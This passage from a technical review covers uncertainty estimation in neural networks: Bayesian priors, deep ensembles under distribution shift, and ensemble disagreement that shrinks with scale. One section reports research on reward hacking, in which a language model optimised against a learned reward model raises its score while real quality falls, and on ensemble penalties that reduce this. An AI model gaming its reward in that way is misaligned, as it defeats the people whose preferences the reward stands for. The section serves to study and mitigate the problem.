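This also happens when the inputs are nonzero but obey a fixed linear relation, which leaves one combination of weights untested. If two sensors always give the same reading, the data determine $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$. Networks that scan an image in small patches have the same problem if the patches obey such a relation.

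Izmailov and colleagues checked this on the digits by measuring the first-layer weights along the directions in which the training images hardly vary. The sampled weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the weights from ordinary training were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation made the sampled network perform worse and barely affected the ordinary one. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The theory predicts this pattern, and a sampler that had not converged would not obviously produce it.

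The same gap appears with small data sets, because inputs may not vary along a given direction in 50 examples even if they do in 50,000. With 50 training digits, the sampled network got 53.4% right and the ordinarily trained one got 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they were equally accurate. A system that learns by cautious trials has little data during its riskiest period.

### Why rougher approximations did better

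Izmailov and colleagues suggest that earlier approximate Bayesian networks often did well on shifted data because they approximated the posterior inaccurately. Those results had seemed to be evidence for the Bayesian approach. Deep ensembles average several ordinarily trained networks, so they share the near-zero weights, and dropout starts from one such network. Variational inference with independent weights also did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in their test on digits with random noise, with 62.5% correct compared with 43.2%. Ordinary training got 70.6%.

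The two identical sensors show why, and why this matters to anyone who needs the spread. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data determine $w_1 + w_2$ to within 0.1. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. But the approximation treats the weights as independent, so their sum and difference must have the same variance, and the best fit gives the sum and the difference each a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the sensors later disagree and read 2 and 0, a linear model's prediction has a spread of 1.42 under the exact posterior but only 0.20 under the approximation.

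So the approximation is unaffected by noise that breaks the relation between the sensors, but its uncertainty is only a seventh of what follows from its own prior. Good accuracy on corrupted images therefore does not show that a method's uncertainty is large enough. When one input is always zero, the approximation loses its protection against noise, because a single weight can keep its prior even in the simple family.

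### A prior that follows the training inputs

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to change the prior on the first layer. They call it EmpCov, and it replaces the same variance for all weights with

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot gets a wide prior, and a direction in which they never vary gets only the variance $\epsilon$.

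For a small convolutional network on the digits, this prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, from 90.73% to 96.5%. It helped little with fog and brightness changes, which shift all pixels in the same direction. A second prior, which keeps the sum of the weights in each filter small, helped with those. On CIFAR-10, the first prior made the sampled network competitive with deep ensembles, although it was still less accurate than an ordinarily trained network on images with altered contrast. Other standard priors with heavier tails did not close the gap.

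The new prior lowered accuracy in one test. Izmailov and colleagues gave the training digits ten extra pixels that revealed the correct answer, then removed those pixels at test time. A fully connected network classified 90.83% of the test digits correctly with the ordinary prior and 86.95% with the new one. The ten pixels varied strongly in training, so the new prior allowed large weights on them.

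A more basic objection for safety decisions is that the new prior improves accuracy by assuming that whatever did not vary in training does not matter. This is right for noise in the corner of a photograph, since the corner has nothing to do with the digit, but tilt may well affect the cost of a robot's movements. In the example with the tilt sensor, the new prior gives $w_2$ a variance of $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the prediction on the slope goes back to 1 and the spread falls to 0.03, so the model's prediction is nearly certain for a condition that never occurred in training.

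### Later work on priors and missing uncertainty

These 2021 results come from small networks and small images because accurate sampling required too much computation for anything larger. The proof about untested weights does not depend on size, but it does not establish how much accuracy a large modern network would lose.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, go in the opposite direction from EmpCov and let the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. Their example, which is similar to the tilt sensor, is a yes-or-no prediction from two inputs, one of which was constant in training. Their prior multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" that the hypothesis gives for the new input. This factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when the hypothesis is 99% certain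 of either answer. Hypotheses that are confident about an unfamiliar input therefore lose influence, and the averaged prediction becomes less certain.

Computing this for each input would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to produce the posterior for the last layer directly. They create the shifted examples it needs by drawing many small random samples from the training data. These samples can change how often each kind of input occurs, but a tilt reading that is zero in all the training data is also zero in every sample. The second network therefore has to extrapolate in the case that motivates the method. Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

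Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that a more general error remains whatever prior is used. Training on limited data always involves a preference for simpler functions, which can make predictions systematically wrong even if the network could represent the truth. If all the plausible models make the same error, the spread of their predictions does not reflect it. They conclude that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty should be used in high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand these limits.

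### Calibration over the prior and calibration for one system

An exact posterior does come with a guarantee. Suppose someone draws the true parameters $\theta^*$ from the prior and generates the data $\mathcal{D}$ from them. Let $C(\mathcal{D})$ be a region that holds 95% of the posterior. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\theta^* \in C(\mathcal{D})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big[\theta^* \in C(\mathcal{D}) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]\Big] = 0.95.$$

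The inner probability is 95% for every data set by construction, so the average is also 95%, regardless of the amount of data or the complexity of the network. But the average covers all the systems that the prior could have produced, and an engineer has only one system.

If the tilt weights $w_2$ of many robots follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, intervals based on that prior are right for 95% of the robots on any slope. But for a robot with $w_2 = 1$, the true cost at a tilt of 3 is 4, while the model predicts 1.00 with a spread of 0.30. This error of ten spreads recurs every time the robot is on that slope, and more data from the flat floor would not change it. The prior does not exclude the truth here, as in the coin example, but it makes the truth so improbable that the margin is useless.

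The width of the prior can also decide whether the system acts. With a cost limit of 2 and a multiplier $\beta$ of 2, the bound at a tilt of 1 is 2.82 under the wide prior and 1.20 under the narrow one, so the system rejects the action under the wide prior and accepts it under the narrow one, though both models fit the data equally well. Tests on familiar inputs help little in choosing between them. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that the accuracy of its sampled networks was robust to the scale of the prior.

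Engineers can check for this before deployment. They can compute the directions in which the training inputs hardly vary and see whether a planned action would move the system along one of them. They can also repeat the decision with a wider prior, as they can with a shorter length scale in a Gaussian process. If the decision changes, it depends on the prior, and they can settle it by collecting data that vary in that direction. Both checks are harder when the lack of variation arises deeper in the network. If a hidden unit stays at zero throughout training, for example, the data don't constrain the weights that follow it, even when every input varies.

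## Deep ensembles on shifted inputs and as judges of reward

Deep ensembles classified corrupted photographs better than the accurately sampled Bayesian network did. They are also easy to build, because this just means training a network several times. But a safety margin based on disagreement between the networks works only if that disagreement grows where their predictions are wrong.

### Training the networks and reading their disagreement

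To fit each network's mean $\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

If a prediction is off by 2, the loss is 7.3 when the network predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 1.2 when it predicts 2, and 2.3 when it predicts 10. Training therefore favours a noise estimate that matches the size of the errors. The usual loss for classification, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, favours accurate probabilities in the same way. The ensemble then averages its members' probabilities.

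They also tried bagging, an older approach that trains each member on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict only a mean on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and used the variance of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty. This gave poorer estimates than networks that also learned the noise. A safety rule that measures uncertainty only by disagreement between networks therefore relies on the weaker of these two methods.

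Their tests of the combined prediction were more encouraging. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Ensembles trained on handwritten digits made less certain predictions on letters, and this effect grew with the number of members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so their disagreement did not reveal that they were all wrong.

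### Calibration under increasing corruption

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles under distribution shift comes from a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on digits, photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements, then made the test data progressively less like the training data. They rotated and shifted the digits, and corrupted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. For the advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones.

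Their measures included the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is right 79% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, that group's gap is 11 percentage points.

The table gives this error in percentage points across the shifted versions of three data sets. Each cell gives the median, then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the shifted versions exceeded. Recalibration here means rescaling one network's confidence using held-out data from the original distribution.

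| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| One network, recalibrated | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

For every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates worsened as the shift increased. The ensembles deteriorated most slowly on the photographs, and ensembles of five members had most of the advantage. On the advertisements, the ensembles ranked the records more accurately than a single network, but their calibration error was no better. On the digits, variational inference did best.

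Recalibration worked well on data like the training data, but it lost much of its benefit under heavy corruption and increased the error on the advertisements. The SOOPER paper suggests recalibration in practice, but these results show that it establishes little about states the system has not visited.

A test on bacterial DNA better shows how reliable the estimates are in absolute terms. The classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria and then received sequences from those ten and from 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

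### Whether one larger network does as well

These studies mostly measured the ensemble's total confidence, which combines the uncertainty of each member with the disagreement between them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. They measured a network's uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to class $i$. The ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly

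$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(p)]}_{\text{average member}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[p_i]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.42, which is the sum of that average and the networks' disagreement of 0.08.

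Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble members disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary images with the same average member uncertainty, as they would if disagreement were a separate signal of unfamiliar inputs. They tested ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but among images with equal member uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on shifted images came with extra uncertainty in the individual networks, which can also be measured with a single network.

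For safety, the worrying inputs are those on which every network is confident and wrong. The result implies that the networks disagree about as much on a shifted image as on an ordinary one when they are equally confident on both. Ovadia and colleagues found that a given level of confidence comes with more errors after a shift, so a given level of disagreement probably does too.

Abe and colleagues also explain that disagreement measures how much the averaged prediction improves on the networks' mean Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In the example above, if the first class is correct, the two networks score 0.02 and 0.50, and the averaged prediction scores 0.18, which is 0.08 better than their mean. If the second class is correct, they score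 1.62 and 0.50, and the averaged prediction scores 0.98, again 0.08 better than their mean. The improvement always equals the disagreement, but the error that remains can be 0.18 or 0.98.

A single larger network brings much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four copies of one network with a single bigger network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. Across images, the gains from the ensemble and from the bigger network had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. More generally, a network's performance on ordinary images closely predicts its performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same linear trend as single networks. Combining different architectures in one ensemble did not change this.

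Ovadia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion about size. They doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images, while Ovadia and colleagues' doubling may not have been enough to match it.

### How far the objection reaches

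Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles improve on their members and that a single network of equal performance can be hard to train, and they do not advise against using ensembles. In a separate test, they found that exact Bayesian inference gives more variance on shifted data after the same control. They therefore object to treating ensemble members as samples from a true posterior, and they advise caution in using disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their evidence comes from image classification with very large networks, and they do not claim that it extends to other kinds of ensemble, such as random forests.

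Later work has kept deep ensembles and looked for better ways to interpret their outputs. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) still describes them as often better than approximate Bayesian methods under distribution shift. Its score compares the gap between the two most likely classes with the disagreement among ensemble members, so that disagreement about classes with no chance of being predicted does not affect the decision.

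A single measure of disagreement can also hide a rare danger. If the average probability of a class is 1%, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01, however much the members disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, therefore divide each class's variance by twice its average probability. They tested this on a system that refers uncertain retinal photographs to a doctor. Ranking cases by this figure for the severe grades of disease, instead of by mutual information, reduced the risk from missed severe cases by 34.7%. They used a Bayesian neural network, but the calculation also works for an ensemble.

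The reason to keep several networks is clearer in regression. A classifier can express doubt through its probabilities, but a regression network's noise estimate is trained only on errors near the training data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small tabular datasets. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble whose members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member has only a few vectors of its own to rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. On California housing data, ten members needed 3,704 parameters, compared with 14,100 for ten separate networks.

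To create a shift, they took two influential features and moved every row in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one from the training data to the test data. The table shows the average epistemic uncertainty before and after the shift. For the two regression tasks, California and Diabetes, this is a variance, with the data scaled from 0 to 1. For the others it is mutual information.

| Data set | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble | Dropout |
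|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.001 → 0.386 | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.013 → 0.176 |
| Diabetes | 0.000 → 0.001 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.027 → 0.029 |
| Adult (income) | 0.027 → 0.031 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.022 → 0.022 |
| Breast cancer | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.004 → 0.007 |
| Phoneme (speech) | 0.007 → 0.017 | 0.009 → 0.026 | 0.022 → 0.034 |

On the California data, disagreement between ensemble members rose sharply, while the members' own noise estimates rose only from 0.010 to 0.031. This differs from the pattern in image classification, although Blørstad and colleagues did not compare rows with equal member uncertainty. The ensembles' root mean squared error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while a single network's rose to 0.54.

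The size of the estimated uncertainty was still wrong. The deep ensemble's error of 0.18 corresponds to a mean square of about 0.03, but its total predicted variance was 0.417, roughly 13 times as much. The single network's predicted variance was 0.044 and its mean squared error was about 0.29, so its estimate was too small by a factor of more than 6. A safety rule based on these variances would be too cautious with the ensemble and dangerously confident with the single network. Yet the single network got the best calibration scores on this data set, because those scores count how many values fall inside the intervals and ignore how far outside the others fall. A model can therefore score well despite some very large errors.

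On Diabetes, Adult and Breast cancer, the shift barely changed the reported epistemic uncertainty, which is not necessarily a failure. Blørstad and colleagues report similar prediction errors on the shifted Diabetes data, and by their formula only about half of each shifted test set consists of extreme rows. If the relationship between inputs and output continues smoothly into the extremes, the models had little new to learn there.

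Different methods can give very different estimates on the same data. On the shifted Diabetes data, the epistemic variance was 0.029 with dropout and 0.001 with the deep ensemble. A margin of two standard deviations would be 0.34 with dropout and 0.06 with the ensemble, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models understated total uncertainty on this data set, but we can't tell from a coverage test whether the epistemic part or the noise part was too small.

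BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on most of these tasks. Blørstad and colleagues note that another 2026 study, by Zamyatin and others, found BatchEnsemble clearly worse on images. They suggest that the ensemble members cannot differ enough in networks that reuse their weights across an image. They add that this does not fully explain that study's results, because BatchEnsemble also did worse there with an ordinary network on digits.

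### A penalty on disagreement between reward models

In all of these tests, the experimenters chose the shifted inputs. Optimisation against a learned model creates its own shift, as happens when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Past some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality that people would see falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

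Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for a response: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty on disagreement,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k R_i \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean score. The last of these is the safety rule in another form. The variance replaces the spread, $\lambda$ replaces the multiplier $\beta$, and the margin lowers a reward instead of raising a cost. The following made-up scores show what each rule can and cannot do, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

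| Response | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4.5 from all | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 7 from all | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mean selects A over B because of one faulty model, while the other two rules correctly select B. All three rules rank C above both because no member detects the error.

Asking people about every response would have cost too much, so Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the five smaller models were trained on those labels. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. They then optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and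 the highest-scoring one is selected. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), training changes the language model's weights in small steps to raise the score, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The lowest-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

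Under PPO, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and stopped it when combined with a small penalty of 0.01 on distance from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the result was noticeably worse. The ensembles also helped when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models or more data.

These gains are substantial, but the large model that labelled the training pairs also graded the results. If it overrates some kind of response that people would reject, the experiment counts those responses as good.

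### Errors that the members share

Coste and colleagues observe that the lowest-score rule works as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward. Their five models had few ways to differ, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones. Only the random starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data varied.

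*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models pretrained separately with different random seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised better. But even these did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. Separate pretraining gives members different starting points, but they still learn from the same preference data, so a misleading pattern in that data can affect them all.

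Adding members does not help with this. Suppose all the cost models in an ensemble share an error with a standard deviation of 2, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 1. Only their individual errors make the members disagree, so the spread is about 1. The error of the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 1/5}$, or 2.05, with five members and 2.00 with 50. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of two spreads is too small about 16% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the spread were correct.

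The robot with the tilt sensor is an extreme case. Five ordinarily trained networks would all predict almost the same cost on a slope, so their spread would be close to zero whatever the true cost is.

Pretraining on a common data set may also make ensemble disagreement harder to interpret in other tasks. Toure and Stephens found that their per-class measure and mutual information both became less reliable when a network pretrained on one task was adapted to another (transfer learning). They cite work by de Jong and others from the same year in which ensembles of pretrained networks separated noise from ignorance less well than ensembles trained from scratch.

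### Later reward ensembles

Much of the later work on reward ensembles has tried to reduce the computing resources they need, often by having members share more of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single network with three final scoring layers. Under PPO, it reached about the same quality as three separate reward models, as judged by a larger reward model. It needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model built from several specialised parts, reports another comparison in which members with small trainable additions throughout a shared network resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate final layers.

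*UMM-RM* also lists methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. This can make the reward more reliable on unfamiliar responses, but it leaves only one model, so there is no spread between models' scores to base a penalty on.

To test for shared errors directly, developers can optimise against the ensemble, collect the responses with high scores and low disagreement, and ask people to rate them. If people reject many of these responses, the members share an error that no multiplier on the disagreement can correct. Developers can also score the same responses with a reward model that had different pretraining and different preference data. A low score would reveal a problem, but a high score would not rule one out. For most responses, the human check takes only the raters' time. For a robot, the equivalent check is to carry out the actions that all the models predict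 are safe, which could be dangerous.

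## Disagreement that shrinks as ensembles and networks grow

An ensemble's disagreement misses errors that its members share, and it can also miss individual errors if each member is itself an average of many predictors. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and suspects that it also happens inside large single networks. If so, a larger model's estimated epistemic uncertainty can be lower than a smaller model's even if the larger model hasn't learned more about the cases that matter.

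### Why averages agree

Suppose an engineer trains many networks and divides them at random into $S$ groups of $M$. Group $\mathcal{E}_i$ predicts by averaging its networks, whose weights are $\theta_{i,1}, \dots, \theta_{i,M}$:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{E}_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_{i,j}).$$

As $M$ grows, every group's average prediction approaches the average over all the networks the training procedure could produce. The groups then make the same prediction, so the mutual information between group and outcome $Y$ falls to zero.

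The individual networks still disagree as much as before. The chain rule for mutual information shows where their disagreement has gone:

$$\underbrace{I[Y; \theta_{I,J} \mid x]}_{\text{all networks}} = \underbrace{I[Y; \mathcal{E}_I \mid x]}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I[Y; \theta_{I,J} \mid \mathcal{E}_I, x]}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

The subscripts $I$ and $J$ stand for a randomly chosen group and a randomly chosen network in it. As the groups grow, the total disagreement and the disagreement within groups both approach the disagreement across all possible networks, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero.

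Suppose two networks forecast a 10% chance of collision and two forecast 90%, the same forecasts as in the earlier entropy example. Their epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. If the engineer pairs networks that agree, the disagreement between the pairs is still 0.53 bits. If each pair has one network of each kind, both pairs predict 50% and the disagreement between them is zero.

This can change a safety decision. The running example has a predicted cost of 19, a limit of 25 and a $\beta$ of 2. Suppose the cost predictions of individual networks have a standard deviation of 3.5. The bound is then 26, and the rule rejects the policy. If the engineer replaces each network with an average of four, the standard deviation between averages is $3.5/\sqrt{4} = 1.75$. The bound falls to 22.5, so the rule accepts the policy.

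The smaller number correctly describes how far one such average lies from the average of all possible networks, but the margin has to cover the distance to the true cost. Under the Bayesian assumption that the true system is equally likely to resemble any of the networks, that distance is still about 3.5. An engineer who knows the groups can avoid the error by measuring disagreement between individual networks.

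### Experiments with explicit groups

Kirsch trained ten groups of small networks on four noisy points from a sine curve, increasing the size of each group from 1 to 64 networks. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them fell steadily, even in the gaps between the training points. Random forests, which average decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

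He then took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped them into ensembles of different sizes, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The main text and appendix describe the networks as Wide-ResNet-28-1, but a figure caption calls them ResNet-50. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison, because every grouping contains the same 24 networks and gives the same overall average.

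Kirsch tested whether disagreement could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Kirsch measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher disagreement score than a random CIFAR-10 image. As the groups grew, disagreement on the house numbers concentrated near zero and detection slowly got worse. Kirsch describes the loss as modest but large enough to cancel the advantage over simpler methods that use a network's confidence.

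Some of this loss may come from the smaller number of groups. If individual predictions have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected variance between $S$ groups of $M$ networks is

$$\frac{S-1}{S}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The expected disagreement is $0.96\sigma^2$ for 24 single networks and $0.04\sigma^2$ for two groups of 12, a 23-fold drop. Averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12, and the small number of groups for a factor of almost 2. A score based on only two groups is also noisy, which alone could hurt detection. The sine experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the number of groups fixed.

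### Wider networks trained on digits

Engineers rarely build ensembles of ensembles, so it matters more in practice whether disagreement also shrinks as ordinary networks grow. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, multiplying the width of both hidden layers by up to 128. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Width factor | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy |
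|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

As the networks widened, their disagreement on the clothing images halved, although none had been trained on clothing. Accuracy on the digits hardly changed, and detection of the clothing improved slightly. The detection measure, AUROC, depends only on how the images rank by disagreement, which fell more on the digits than on the clothing. Average disagreement on clothing was about 6 times that on digits in the narrowest networks and about 11 times in the widest. The decline stopped at a width factor of about 32, so these results do not show disagreement going to zero.

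### Whether a wide network averages internally

Kirsch proposes implicit ensembling as the explanation. Each layer of a network adds up contributions from many units, and image networks often average over positions in the image. A wide network might therefore act like an average of many smaller ones, and an ensemble of wide networks like an ensemble of ensembles.

To test this, he tried to extract the smaller networks. He took one MNIST network with a width factor of 64 and trained ten masks, each keeping some units and dropping the rest. The training rewarded masks that differed from each other and still classified the digits well. The ten sub-networks recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained wide networks. This shows that one wide network contains several working classifiers that disagree, but it is weaker evidence that the full network averages them, because the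 training searched for masks that differed. The entropy of the sub-networks' combined prediction was also worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

Kirsch also tested image classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet. He removed the final averaging over image positions and treated each tile's prediction as an ensemble member. For the ResNet models, disagreement between the tiles of the finest grid identified unreliable predictions somewhat better than the original network's entropy did, by accuracy and likelihood, but calibration error was worse. The results changed after he rescaled the models' confidence. He calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

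*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that the variance due to random starting weights shrinks in inverse proportion to width, as it would if a wide network simply averaged independent parts. But ensembles of narrower networks performed worse than a single wide one, so a wide network does more than average narrow ones.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) argues that an ensemble's variance mainly reflects how much its predictions would change with a larger model, and is less informative about how much data there is. If so, disagreement would shrink even in regions without data once the networks are so large that further growth barely changes their predictions.

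Kirsch also mentions a connection, which he calls speculative, to a theory of infinitely wide networks. He writes that all random initializations lead to the same function in this theory, but that is too general. In the usual version, networks keep part of their random initial function away from the training data, so an ensemble of infinitely wide networks can still disagree there.

### Large networks with little data

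In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network size and the amount of data together. They expected disagreement to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

In one experiment, ten ResNet18 networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. With a thousand or more training images, disagreement among the networks fell as data was added, as expected, but with fewer images it rose. For the smallest training sets, disagreement was also about the same on correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it did little to distinguish errors from correct predictions.

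They then measured disagreement in simpler networks with two hidden layers, varying the network size and the amount of data. They used ensembles of ten and, separately, dropout with 30 random passes. On MNIST, larger networks disagreed less at every amount of data. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was highest for small networks with little data and for large networks with a lot of data. It was low for large networks with little data, where they had expected it to peak. They call this region the hole.

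Inside the hole, the AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs fell below 0.5. The networks disagreed less on the house numbers than on the kind of image they were trained on, so a rule that refuses the inputs with the most disagreement would mostly refuse the wrong ones. The same reversal occurred for small networks trained on a lot of data, while large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well.

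Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. One possible contributor is their training schedule, which fixed the number of passes through the data. Networks trained on few images therefore received few weight updates and may have stayed close to their vague initial predictions. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) instead attributes the problem to poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior, and reports that an extra term in the ensemble's training loss restores the expected behaviour without reducing accuracy. Whatever the cause, a system that learns by cautious trials with a large network would start with little data, when the ensemble's disagreement can be misleadingly low.

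### Tests on larger models

Newer studies of image networks find that the trend depends on how one computes the spread. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers. In ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters, it rose with size under a variational method called IVON and stayed nearly flat with dropout.

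In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters and held out three classes to use as unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, while accuracy and detection of the held-out classes improved, as in Kirsch's MNIST test.

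Christensen and colleagues trace part of this fall to the entropy formula. Suppose five networks give a collision an average probability of 1%. They disagree most if one predicts 5% and the others predict zero, so at most 0.024 of the 0.081 bits of total entropy, or 29%, can count as epistemic. With ten networks, one could predict 10% and the rest zero, which raises the limit to 42%. The limit applies to predictions close to certainty, which larger networks make more often. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact limit for two classes, leave the general case as a conjecture, and say that it is not the only cause of the fall.

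Adding members to an ensemble therefore raises the share of uncertainty that the formula can attribute to disagreement, and it did so in their experiments. This is compatible with Kirsch's result, because the disagreement in his result disappears when one averages members before comparing them. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are also much lower than estimates of aleatoric uncertainty in image-segmentation models, though *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found the gap smaller in ensembles.

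Disagreement shrinks slowly as language models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) compared models that differ only in random seed, and pairs of similarly sized models from different generations. They measured disagreement by how much combining the models lowers prediction loss. This disagreement fell by about 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the model family. It was higher on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, but it shrank with size there too.

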